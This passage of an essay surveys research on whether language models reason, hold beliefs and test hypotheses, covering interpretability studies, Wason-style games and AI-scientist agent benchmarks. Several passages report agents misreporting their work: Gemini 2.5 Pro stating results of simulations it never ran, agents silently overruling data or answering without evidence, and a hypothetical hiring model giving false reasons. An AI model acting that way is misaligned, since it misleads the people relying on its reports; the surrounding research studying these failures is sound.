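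To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the network on a program, then on the same program with a different digit at the start of the chain. They copied activations from the second run into the first, one location at a time. If the network then gave the new digit, that location must have been carrying the value. This let them follow the value from line to line through successive layers. They also found separate sets of numbers that encoded digits and variable names. Swapping only the set for digits had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the set for names did in 87%.

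The procedure is the same whichever letters and digits appear, so it is a clear case of what Shea calls non-content-specific computation and goes well beyond Buckner's lower bound. Millière and Buckner leave open whether it amounts to a bare inferential transition, since it is unclear whether the representations are sentence-like and whether the rule is as robust as one a programmer had built in. The training and test programs had chains of at most four steps, and in the four-step programs the interventions traced the value only part of the way. The network had also learned only this task. The experiment therefore shows that a network of this type can learn a general rule from examples, but not that a chatbot has learned one from the internet.

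In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it gave the correct answer, C, a higher probability than B. They then looked for a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for the result. Early layers push the model towards B because B followed "all A are" earlier in the argument. Other components detect that B has appeared twice and suppress it, and later ones carry C to the end of the sentence. Performance fell when the researchers disabled this circuit, and recovered when they kept it and disabled everything else they were studying.

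The circuit also worked when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or changed "all" to "each". It worked on its own for true premises about familiar things, such as men, humans and mortality. But it could not restore the model's performance on arguments with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." The circuit was still necessary for these arguments, but other parts of the network that encode knowledge of the world interfered with it.

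Kim and colleagues conclude that language models learn reasoning mechanisms that transfer across subjects, but that these are not abstract logical rules. Their results support the second claim at least as well as the first. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four of the valid forms of argument that the model completed correctly at least 60% of the time, but there were fifteen valid forms, and on one of them the model was right only 4% of the time. Suppressing a repeated term is also different from inferring a conclusion, because the same method would complete "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are" with C, and that argument is invalid. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the several newer models in which the researchers found comparable patterns had no more than about 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models may do better or may be harder to analyze.

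Psychologists have found since the 1980s that people, too, accept an invalid argument more readily if they believe its conclusion. Millière and Buckner describe experiments by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which language models showed the same bias on several kinds of logical problem, and were less confident on the problems that took people longer. If people can be reasoning even when a believable conclusion misleads them, then the interference of knowledge with logic in GPT-2 does not show that the model wasn't reasoning. It is evidence that GPT-2, like most people, doesn't apply a pure rule of logic.

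### Induction and explanation

The philosopher of science Wolfgang Pietsch argues that language models reason inductively. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, he compares their training to finding out which switch works which light in an unfamiliar room. If flipping one switch while leaving the others alone turns on a light, that switch makes a difference to it. If nothing happens, the switch is irrelevant. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference. Pietsch thinks that a network uses the same method to learn which earlier tokens make a difference to the next one. He points out that developers delete repeated passages from the training text and make it as varied as they can, which makes sense if learning depends more on variation than on repetition.

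In his example, "Hund" is a likely continuation when someone is translating "dog" into German, but either word alone would not be enough. A single unit of a network can represent this combination. Let x₁ be 1 if "dog" occurs in the text and 0 if not, and let x₂ do the same for "German". The unit computes

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is 1 if both words occur and 0 otherwise. Other weights, with another layer, give "or" and "not", so a large network can express very complicated conditions. Pietsch therefore regards a trained model as an enormous collection of probabilistic laws, each of which relates a combination of earlier tokens to the probabilities of the next.

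The comparison with the switches is imperfect. The method of difference is reliable only if everything else that might matter stays the same, as Pietsch says, and two passages from the internet usually differ in many ways. A network in training also cannot choose what to vary, as someone flipping a switch can. It has only the variation already in the text, so it is like someone who watches other people use the room for years. That person could learn a lot, but might conclude that a remote-controlled lamp was connected to the switch people usually pressed when they used the remote.

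Pietsch also distinguishes reasoning from forming hypotheses. Other philosophers have argued that training is a series of conjectures and refutations, in which the data refute one hypothesis and another replaces it. Pietsch disagrees, because training adjusts the network slightly after each batch of text, whereas a scientist, as Popper describes one, proposes a bold hypothesis and abandons it if it fails. If Pietsch is right, training a language model involves a great deal of inductive reasoning but no hypotheses. The finished model might still propose a hypothesis in an answer, just as a person can use their eyesight to form a hypothesis even though it developed without any.

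A further worry is that these laws relate words to words, while the driver wants to know about a battery. In Millière and Buckner's summary, Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that a model could at best infer conclusions about bananas from facts about the word "bananas", and that this inference would be too unsound to count as thinking about bananas. One reply is that later training rewards factually accurate answers, which may give the model's internal states the function of tracking bananas, roughly as evolution gave a frog's visual states the function of tracking flies.

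Tests of explanation depend more directly on knowledge of the world, because a good explanation has to fit how things usually happen. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) introduced one of the first such tests for language models. In one example, Jenny comes home to a mess and remembers leaving a window open, and a thief is a more plausible explanation than most. The best model of the day chose the more plausible of two explanations 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people. Most of that gap has since closed, but *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) notes that gains on such tests are hard to separate from the particular subject, the answer format and the method of checking answers.

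Paul Thagard has built computer models of thinking for more than forty years and written extensively about explanatory inference. In a 2021 book, he rated the leading AI systems poorly on nearly every component of intelligence and expected the gaps to take centuries to fill. Thagard (2026), in *AI Boom or Doom?*, withdraws this assessment, adding "I have never been so wrong so fast." He devised benchmarks for explanatory inference and tested ChatGPT against them, and he now considers it better at scientific reasoning than people without an advanced degree. His change of mind is not itself evidence, but he can hardly have chosen his standards to suit these systems, because he set out what he expected of an intelligent machine before they arrived. He also argues that they are poor models of the human mind and brain, which is compatible with his view of their reasoning, since a machine might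 make good explanatory inferences in a very different way from humans.

### Belief

If Boghossian is right about reasoning, whether models reason depends on whether they have beliefs. That condition is relatively easy to meet under interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them best explains its behaviour. Suppose a chatbot, told that the fuel gauge reads zero, advises the driver not to buy a battery, suggests fetching a can of petrol, and says that jump leads will not help. We can explain all three replies by saying that it believes the tank is empty. We could instead list a separate association for each reply, but we would have to add another for every new question, while the same belief would continue to explain the replies.

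Cappelen and Dever reach the same destination by a somewhat different route. They begin with what anyone can observe in an ordinary conversation, and their argument about belief runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT reliably gives correct answers to questions on many topics.
2. Anything that does so knows things about those topics.
3. Anything that knows something believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

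Proponents of the Whole Hog Thesis make a parallel argument from action. Answering is an action, they say, and it implies intentions and goals. They also argue that mental states come in networks, so anyone who grants language models one mental state will end up granting them many. They conclude that language models are full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents.

They insist that this is an argument from evidence, not a claim that having a mind consists in answering questions. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, one may conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might not be. Philosophers' stories of machines that talk without understanding show only that the evidence could mislead, which is true of all evidence.

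But the strength of this evidence depends on the setting. On a film set, a man holding a knife over a body is poor evidence of murder, because actors stage such scenes. Developers train language models on the writing of people who understood what they were saying, so a good imitation would also show signs of understanding. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) adds that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a habit of treating things as human, which makes everyday observation a less secure starting point. Cappelen and Dever could fairly answer that a staged murder has no real victim, whereas many of the chatbot's answers really are correct, including answers to questions that nobody had asked before.

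The step from correct answers to knowledge is also open to doubt. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man, Adam, who accepts that the chatbot Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They say he has turned a long run of correct answers into an unexplained fluke. But a railway timetable also gives a long run of correct answers, and we can explain its success without supposing that it knows anything. It is reasonable to reply that a timetable does not understand questions, but this makes the whole argument depend on the claim that ChatGPT does understand them, which the sceptic denied in the first place.

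Goldstein and Levinstein work in the opposite direction, starting from existing theories of the mind and applying them to language models. They first ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, and they find strong evidence for such states on each of the main theories. The states carry information, affect what the model writes, and result from training, which is a selective process. Some also mirror the structure of what they represent. For example, a model's representations of colours stand in relations like those between the colours themselves. But a belief also has to combine with desires to produce action, and Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether this happens in models. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive, but doubt that it settles whether the outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing a goal.

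### How to test for a belief

A traditional way to discover what people believe is to offer them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person. So they propose looking for an internal marker of truth, something by which the network distinguishes sentences it treats as true from those it treats as false. They set four conditions, each of which a marker can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

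- Accuracy: it should be right about plain facts that the model has had every opportunity to learn.
- Coherence: if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the model should rely on it in deciding what to write.

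Herrmann and Levinstein showed that accuracy alone is not enough when they tested a probe that other researchers had trained to recognise true sentences. The probe was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, which included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the level of chance. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probe had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, such as being a common statement on the internet. A rival method, which looked for a marker that took opposite values for a sentence and its negation, was fragile too, because many things besides the model's own beliefs are coherent. For example, what most Westerners believe is fairly coherent.

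This is a failure of the probes and does not show that models have no beliefs. If a brain scanner could detect what people thought of "Penguins can fly" but not what they thought of "Penguins cannot fly", we would blame the scanner. Still, until a probe passes, the internal evidence for belief is weaker than the internal evidence that models keep track of grammar or of a game board. This would not trouble Cappelen and Dever, who deny that such methods can reveal a model's mental states at all. People worked out one another's beliefs for thousands of years without examining neurons. Herrmann and Levinstein looked at models' internals partly because the models of 2024 did so little besides produce text. That reason is now weaker, because an AI agent that works on a task for hours gives an interpreter much more behaviour to go on.

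### Errors and instability

A language model may answer a question one way and a paraphrase of it another way. This makes it hard to say what the model believes, since a person who believes that a tank is empty will normally say so however the question is worded. Some of this variation comes from drawing tokens at random and means little, but any that remains without the randomness is more serious. People are also inconsistent, and psychologists have shown that rewording a choice can reverse what people choose. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. By that standard, a model might have firm beliefs about the capital of France and none about the merits of a tax, as is probably true of many people.

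Models that could solve advanced mathematical problems have failed at variations on the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If the puzzle says two kilograms of feathers, a model that answers that they weigh the same is plainly responding to the puzzle's resemblance to the original. Cappelen and Dever warn against concluding from such mistakes that there is no mind behind them. Children also give bizarre answers and make things up, and beings with perfect memories would be wrong to deny that humans have minds just because we cannot recall what happened 742 days ago.

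They are right that errors are compatible with reasoning, but errors of this kind are still informative. A person who falls for the feathers has usually read too fast and will see the mistake when told to look again. If a model kept failing after such a hint, or failed whenever a problem departed from its usual wording, it would be reasonable to think that it had never had the rule. The network that Wu and colleagues trained suggests why the evidence is so often mixed. Even after it had learned to follow chains of any length in its programs, it kept using its old shortcut when the answer was in the first line. A system can evidently contain both a general method and a crude one. A failure, or a success on a familiar problem, may therefore show only that the system used the crude method on that occasion.

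The text in which a model appears to reason is limited evidence that it does reason. Millière and Buckner report that some models did even better after training on reasoning text that was invalid or nonsensical. Writing at length does help a model, because it can then solve problems that require more sequential steps than it can carry out in producing a single token. But the text may help even if the words don't mean to the model what they mean to a reader. Each line of a mathematician's proof normally depends on what the earlier lines say, which may not be true of the text a model writes.

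People also give sincere explanations of their choices that turn out to be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants, lets race influence its recommendations and gives respectable reasons for them. A human interviewer could do the same without knowing it. In both cases, the false explanation shows that the interviewer's account of how it reached its conclusion is unreliable, but it would be odd to say that the human had not reasoned at all. With the model, a researcher can at least rerun the interview with only the applicant's race changed.

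## Whether models test and revise the hypotheses they propose

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They had to find the rule by proposing their own triples, and an experimenter told them whether each one fitted. The rule was only that the numbers had to go up, but a typical participant guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12, heard "yes" and became more confident in the guess.

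H is the set of triples that fit the player's guess, and R is the set that fit the true rule. Here every triple in H is also in R, so testing triples from H always gets a yes and never shows the player that the guess is too narrow. Only a triple outside H can refute the guess. The triple 1, 2, 3 does so, because the guess predicts a no and the answer is yes. The triple 6, 4, 2 is also outside H, but it doesn't refute the guess, because the answer is no, as the guess predicts.

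Psychologists took the preference for tests inside H as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence in favour of what one already believes. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that such tests are sometimes the right ones. It depends on how the guess relates to the rule:

| Relation | Guess (H) | True rule (R) | Tests that refute the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is narrower than R | Even numbers going up by two | Numbers going up | Outside H only, such as 1, 2, 3 (answer: yes) |
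| H is wider than R | Numbers going up | Even numbers going up by two | Inside H only, such as 1, 2, 3 (answer: no) |
| H and R partly overlap | Numbers going up | Even numbers | Inside H, such as 1, 2, 3 (no), or outside it, such as 6, 4, 2 (yes) |

A player can't know in advance which row applies, so it makes sense to try both kinds of test.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Failing to Falsify* that six of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule on their first attempt and 21 found it in the end. Those who were right the first time had proposed about 1.8 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that agreed with it, compared with about 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

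### Language models at the same game

In many tests of abduction, language models can't make this kind of mistake, because they never get to test anything. Abe and colleagues, for instance, gave models puzzles like the one about the white balls and the bag, and asked which hypothesis explained the observation, or whether neither was a good explanation. Without worked examples, GPT-4 never chose "neither" when it was correct, though it recognised 44% of the matching deductive problems in which nothing followed. With eight worked examples, Llama-3-70B got 63% of these abductive cases right. Both models are now old, but Salimi and colleagues criticise such one-shot tests for a reason that also applies to newer models. Abduction, they argue, usually belongs to a longer process of acting and gathering evidence, and a single answer shows little of that process.

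*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into a word game, partly because language models have very likely read about the original 2, 4, 6 version. The player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and have to discover the rule, "animals". The three items come from a narrower category, vertebrates, so the first guess is usually too narrow. On each turn the player either states a hypothesis and proposes three items to test, or announces a final guess. A second copy of the same model acts as the experimenter. Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

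GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best instruction-tuned model, found it in 41% without the extended reasoning that reasoning models write before they answer. GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, found it in only 12%, so extended reasoning did not guarantee success. Across the twelve models, those that relied more on confirming tests tended to win less often (rank correlation −0.78). About 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were confirming, compared with 66% to 82% for the instruction-tuned models.

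Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that willingness to test outside the current guess is the main driver of success. The design of the games makes that result more likely, because most players are in the situation described in the table's first row, where confirming tests are useless. Still, the link between testing outside the guess and success held when the researchers compared individual games and allowed for differences between models. Some failures began earlier, with the guesses themselves, and good testing can't help a player that never thinks of the right rule, such as "animals". In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point proposed a rule about the words themselves, such as that they all began with the same letter.

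Jhaveri and colleagues provide another reason for doubt. They kept the number triples but varied the rules, and gave each of eleven models 80 games of 45 turns, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio of contradicting to confirming tests from 0.50 to 0.14. Reasoning must have helped in some way other than increasing the share of contradicting tests, perhaps by producing better guesses.

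They also tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. One prompt told the model to pick a property of its last triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. The other asked it to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, so that a "no" is as useful as a "yes". Average success rose from 42% to 56% among the models that reasoned first, but the results were mixed among the rest.

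The researchers also fine-tuned models on tests that a model had proposed under the "opposites" prompt, then removed the prompt. The fine-tuned models did better at the number game and at the Blicket test, in which a player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. One small model also became better at correcting its mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of a set of competition problems, compared with 33% before the training. A larger model improved less, and the difference could have been due to chance.

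Without any special prompt, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 73% of its games, and 72% of Wason's participants eventually found his rule. These figures are not really comparable, because Wason's participants faced one rule and had 45 minutes, while the models faced many rules and could state a new guess on each of 45 turns. But the human results do show that a player who prefers confirming tests may still be testing hypotheses.

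### Agents with laboratories

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating a material, mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure. Others required it to identify something unknown. In one, the agent had to work out which metal ions were in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating it and watching for colour changes, without using up the sample. The study used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) and two scaffolds, which are the programs that prompt a model and pass the results of its tools back to it.

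To see how the agents reasoned, the researchers turned a sample of traces, the logs of what an agent wrote and did, into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, with a supporting quotation for each. It then added arrows between related steps, for example from a piece of evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. A program can search these graphs for patterns such as untested claims, where a hypothesis leads to no test, and ignored evidence, where the agent collects a result but doesn't use it.

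The agent ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and never updated a belief in 71%. It revised a belief because of a refutation in 26%, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in only 7%. A language model labeled the reasoning, and on 25 traces its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other.

These percentages count traces in which a pattern appears, so the 68% figure does not mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. They also depend on what the agent wrote down, which is an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer. Nobody applied the same procedure to human scientists' notebooks. A chemist experienced at identifying solutions may well write "white precipitate, so silver" and move on, and a graph of that entry would also seem to show poor reasoning.

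Ríos-García and colleagues also argue that the agents reasoned in the same way whatever the task required. Their figures suggest some adaptation, since agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces on procedural tasks, where there may be little to revise, and in 60%, still a large share, on tasks that called for hypotheses. The scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. On the harder tasks, giving an agent the first steps of a successful run did not help, and it needed nearly the whole run.

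None of the three models is among the strongest today, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models do better, but they make some of the same mistakes. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 tasks, built mostly from the records of real laboratories. An agent describes any experiment in ordinary language, and a second AI agent looks up the result in the records or calculates it from them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 45.0 out of 100, the highest of the 13 models, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.2. The scoring is strict, and a report that falls short on any core point gets zero. Replaying a sound line of investigation for each problem, taken from the laboratory's records, scored 97.8, but whoever selected it already knew the answer. The most common error in Opus 5.5's decisions was accepting a mechanism without running a test that could distinguish it from its rivals, which is much the same error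 as trying 8, 10, 12 and then announcing the rule.

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of the process goes wrong. Their agents had to discover which of several variables directly affected an outcome. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A will change the outcome, so A looks like a direct cause until someone changes A while holding B fixed. The variables had random names so that agents couldn't guess the answer from general knowledge.

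When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it identified the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. With the same amount of data from experiments that left the other variables free, it was right in 9. When it designed its own experiments, it seldom controlled any variables. In 15 cases, the researchers showed it the causal structure so that it only had to measure the size of each effect, and it still ran no controlled experiments. Across 13 models, the researchers traced 94.5% of errors to experimental design, because the agent drew its conclusion before it had adequate evidence. Multiplying the budget by 125 raised success from 17% to 78%, mostly because agents could try more things.

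Other results from late 2026 are more favourable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared language models with two standard statistical methods for choosing experiments, testing how well each identified the mechanism behind a reaction. After five rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the mechanism more accurately than either method. In a pilot for *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of 84 problems in artificial environments where an agent has to choose what to test, for example to find a counterfeit coin.

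Agents also differ in when they repeat a test. When measurements are noisy, a surprisingly good reading may be luck and is worth checking. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's final choice rested on a single reading in 78% of its attempts, compared with 2% for a simple scripted rule. Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning on, used 69% of its measurements for repeats, compared with 24% to 38% for the scripted strategies. Since one model checked too little and the other too much, a general inability to test hypotheses would be a poor explanation of both results.

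### Updating by Bayes' rule

A single result usually makes a hypothesis somewhat more or less probable, and seldom refutes it. Bayes' rule, the theorem behind the example of Bob's blood test, gives the size of the change. The new probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability times the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses.

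In the example of the car that will not start, the only possible causes are the battery, the oil and an empty tank. The driver switches on the headlights, which are bright, and then looks at the fuel gauge, which reads zero. The priors and the probabilities of the two observations are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Hypothesis | Prior | P(bright lights given h) | P(zero on gauge given h) | After the lights | After the gauge |
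|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Oil | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Empty tank | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

For the first update, the products are 0.07, 0.18 and 0.09, which add up to 0.34, so the battery's new probability is 0.07 / 0.34, or about 0.21. The new probabilities become the priors for the next update. The most probable explanation changes from the battery to the oil and then to the tank. Looking at the gauge first would have given the same final probabilities.

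Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, examined whether language models can test and revise hypotheses. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, all with made-up names. The model received the prior probability of each class and a description of how that class would behave in each experiment. It then chose experiments, saw the results and stated a probability for every class. The researchers compared its answers with the exact probabilities.

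Without written reasoning, the models ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner would have. With reasoning, recent models came very close to the exact probabilities however many results they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner at identifying the protein. In a harder version, no formula gave the answer, so the model had to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it could not run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

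This is hard to reconcile with Floridi and colleagues' claim that a language model only samples from the prior. A model that works out a posterior for fictional proteins can't be repeating what people usually write about them.

The study also found that models' probabilities, which might count as their beliefs, were often inconsistent across separate conversations. If someone gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5, when exactly one of them must happen, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins, for $0.60 and $0.50. They pay $1.10 and are certain to get back only $1. Bets that guarantee a loss like this are called a Dutch book. Asked about related events in separate conversations, models usually gave probabilities that allowed a Dutch book in more than half the cases. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 10% of cases and Gemma in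 one case out of 30. A new conversation starts without the earlier answers, so nothing forces the model to agree with them.

### Right answers that ignore the data

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked whether agents that answer correctly have used the data they were given. They took 18 multiple-choice questions, each of which an agent could answer by analysing a file of data on individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the file without the crucial evidence and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They then ran the same agent on every version.

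In one run, the agent had to say which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The researchers had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the file. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

Agents running Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original files, but they also answered 83% correctly with no file. Zhang and Li count an answer as evidence-grounded if the agent is right on the original file, changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is missing, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. 41% of runs met this standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 98% of the time but scored 35% on evidence-grounded accuracy. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three Claude models, scored highest at 56%, partly because it changed its answers when evidence was missing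 without reporting a problem.

A model that applies Bayes' rule exactly can still reasonably keep its original answer when new evidence points to another. In the protein worlds, the researchers supplied the prior and stated how reliable each experiment was. In a real analysis, the agent has to supply both itself, drawing on its extensive knowledge of biology. Suppose it is 99% sure that PECAM1 is the right gene and the file points to another. It might think there is a 5% chance of seeing such a file if PECAM1 is right, because files get mislabelled, and a 90% chance if the other gene is right. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.0495 and 0.009, so PECAM1 remains about 85% probable.

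This excuses some of the agents' answers, but not all. A careful scientist who overruled the data would mention it, but in most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, the agent did not. The usual biology is also irrelevant if the question is what this particular file shows. The multiple-choice format explains part of the problem, since an agent can rule out the other options even when the evidence for the right one is gone. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit agents received for answers without evidence.

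In the most informative experiment, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, so that agents couldn't use what they already knew about the genes. Accuracy without a file fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with the file hardly changed. Agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So they could analyse the data well enough, but their prior knowledge had apparently made them less likely to follow it.

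Prior knowledge does not always override new data. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude agent data from imaginary worlds with slightly altered laws of physics. In one world, the drag on a moving object rose with its speed to the power 1.6. In one run, the agent's analysis suggested a power of about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because that law was simpler. In another world, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and the agent found the altered law in four runs out of five. In one of these, it rejected Newton's law because the orbit slowly rotated. Leverrier kept Newton's law when he faced a similar irregularity in Mercury's orbit. The study is small and unfinished, with 22 graded runs of a planned 60, so it shows only that an agent can either keep a familiar law despite contrary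 data or revise it. The drag law that the agent reported also predicted new data well enough to pass the test, so the mistake had done little harm so far.

### Making the agent keep a record

One remedy for an agent that forgets or overlooks its own evidence is to make it keep a written record. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, designed software for this called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent must enter each hypothesis in a register, with the probability it assigns to the hypothesis and an observation that would test it. The agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, and if the evidence comes from a computation or an analysis, it must first certify that the result is sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability reaches 0.8 and as refuted once it falls to 0.2. If the agent can't test a hypothesis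 any further, it shelves the hypothesis and gives a reason. The register keeps every entry, so a person can later see what lowered a hypothesis's probability from, say, 0.35 to 0.16.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave an agent running GPT-5.5 questions about which crystal structures a simulation would favour for various compounds, and why. In one run, it proposed 16 hypotheses and either reached a verdict on each or shelved it. An agent with the same model but an ordinary planning scaffold devoted 83% of the relevant steps to tests and none to updating beliefs. The comparison is a little unfair because only the first agent was required to write down its beliefs, and an update that an agent didn't write down would not be counted.

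The protocol makes the agent's reasoning easier to inspect but can't ensure that it is good. The agent states its own probabilities, which need not follow Bayes' rule, and judges the quality of its own evidence. No hypothesis with an initial probability above 0.7 was refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi observe that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it did not test the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. Weaker models also used the register less. GPT-4.1 proposed an average of four hypotheses per run, compared with almost 15 for GPT-5.5, and in one run GPT-4.1 abandoned all of its hypotheses.

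*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested a simpler form of record-keeping. Agents wrote down their findings, the evidence for them and what might refute them, and reread these notes before giving a final hypothesis. The notes led to limited gains. They didn't help with evidence an agent had overlooked, and agents still had to combine their findings into an explanation. Giving agents summaries of the patterns in the data seemed to help more, which suggests that finding the relevant evidence was a large part of the difficulty.

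### A limit of principle or of training

On present evidence, most of these failures look like results of training and prompting. Changing the instructions or the training examples often makes a large difference, which we would not expect if language models were inherently unable to test hypotheses. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents looked for patterns that would predict financial returns. One sentence added to their instructions told them to report a pattern only if it passed a 5% significance test that accounted for everything they had tried. On data with no real pattern, this reduced false discoveries by agents running Opus from 34% to 3%.

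The sentence also reduced the share of real patterns that the agents found, from 74% to 45%. A conventional statistical test with a similar rate of false alarms found about 39%, so the agents were still telling real patterns from false ones at least as well as a standard method. This suggests that the sentence did not simply make them more cautious.

A person wrote the prompt, so a defender of the view that people form hypotheses and machines process data could argue that the method came from that person. People also supplied the five-step procedure that Liu and colleagues used to get three models to run controlled experiments, which the models had never done unprompted. The procedure did not bring them level with stronger models. The objection is weaker against the fine-tuned models of Jhaveri and colleagues, which kept testing their guesses more severely after the prompt was removed. It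 would also apply to people, since scientists are taught to run controls, and the "opposites" prompt comes from a study that trained people in the same way.

Ríos-García and colleagues, who report some of the weakest results for agents, also see the problem as one of training. They expect little from better scaffolds and recommend rewarding models for how they reason as well as for correct answers. Most current training on checkable tasks rewards the answer, so a model that skips the discriminating test and happens to be right gets the same reward as one that ran it. Zhang and Li's 83% shows how often a model can be right without looking at the data.

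It is less clear what training of this kind would teach. A model might learn when a test can refute its guess, or it might just pick up a habit of trying opposites. Games like the one in the second row of the table at the start of this section could distinguish these possibilities, because the guess is too wide and tests outside it are useless. A model with only the habit should do worse in such games after training. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad target rules, so their results fit either possibility.

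## What AI systems have discovered, and what people contributed

The experimenters already knew the answers to most of the tests in the previous section. A discovery is a harder test because nobody had written down the solution for a model to imitate. When a company announces that its AI has discovered something, people may still have done much of the work, from choosing the question to recognising the answer. To find out how much people contributed to each discovery, we can ask who posed the problem, who proposed the answer, who or what tested it, and who accepted it.

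### Five discoveries

3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every one of a list of conditions, each involving three switches. One condition might be "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, about a million for 20 switches and a trillion for 40. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest lists. More than 800 papers assume this hypothesis or a stronger one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

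In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Each company's model had found an algorithm with a running time of

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps, however small c is. OpenAI's algorithm does this only for enormous n. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

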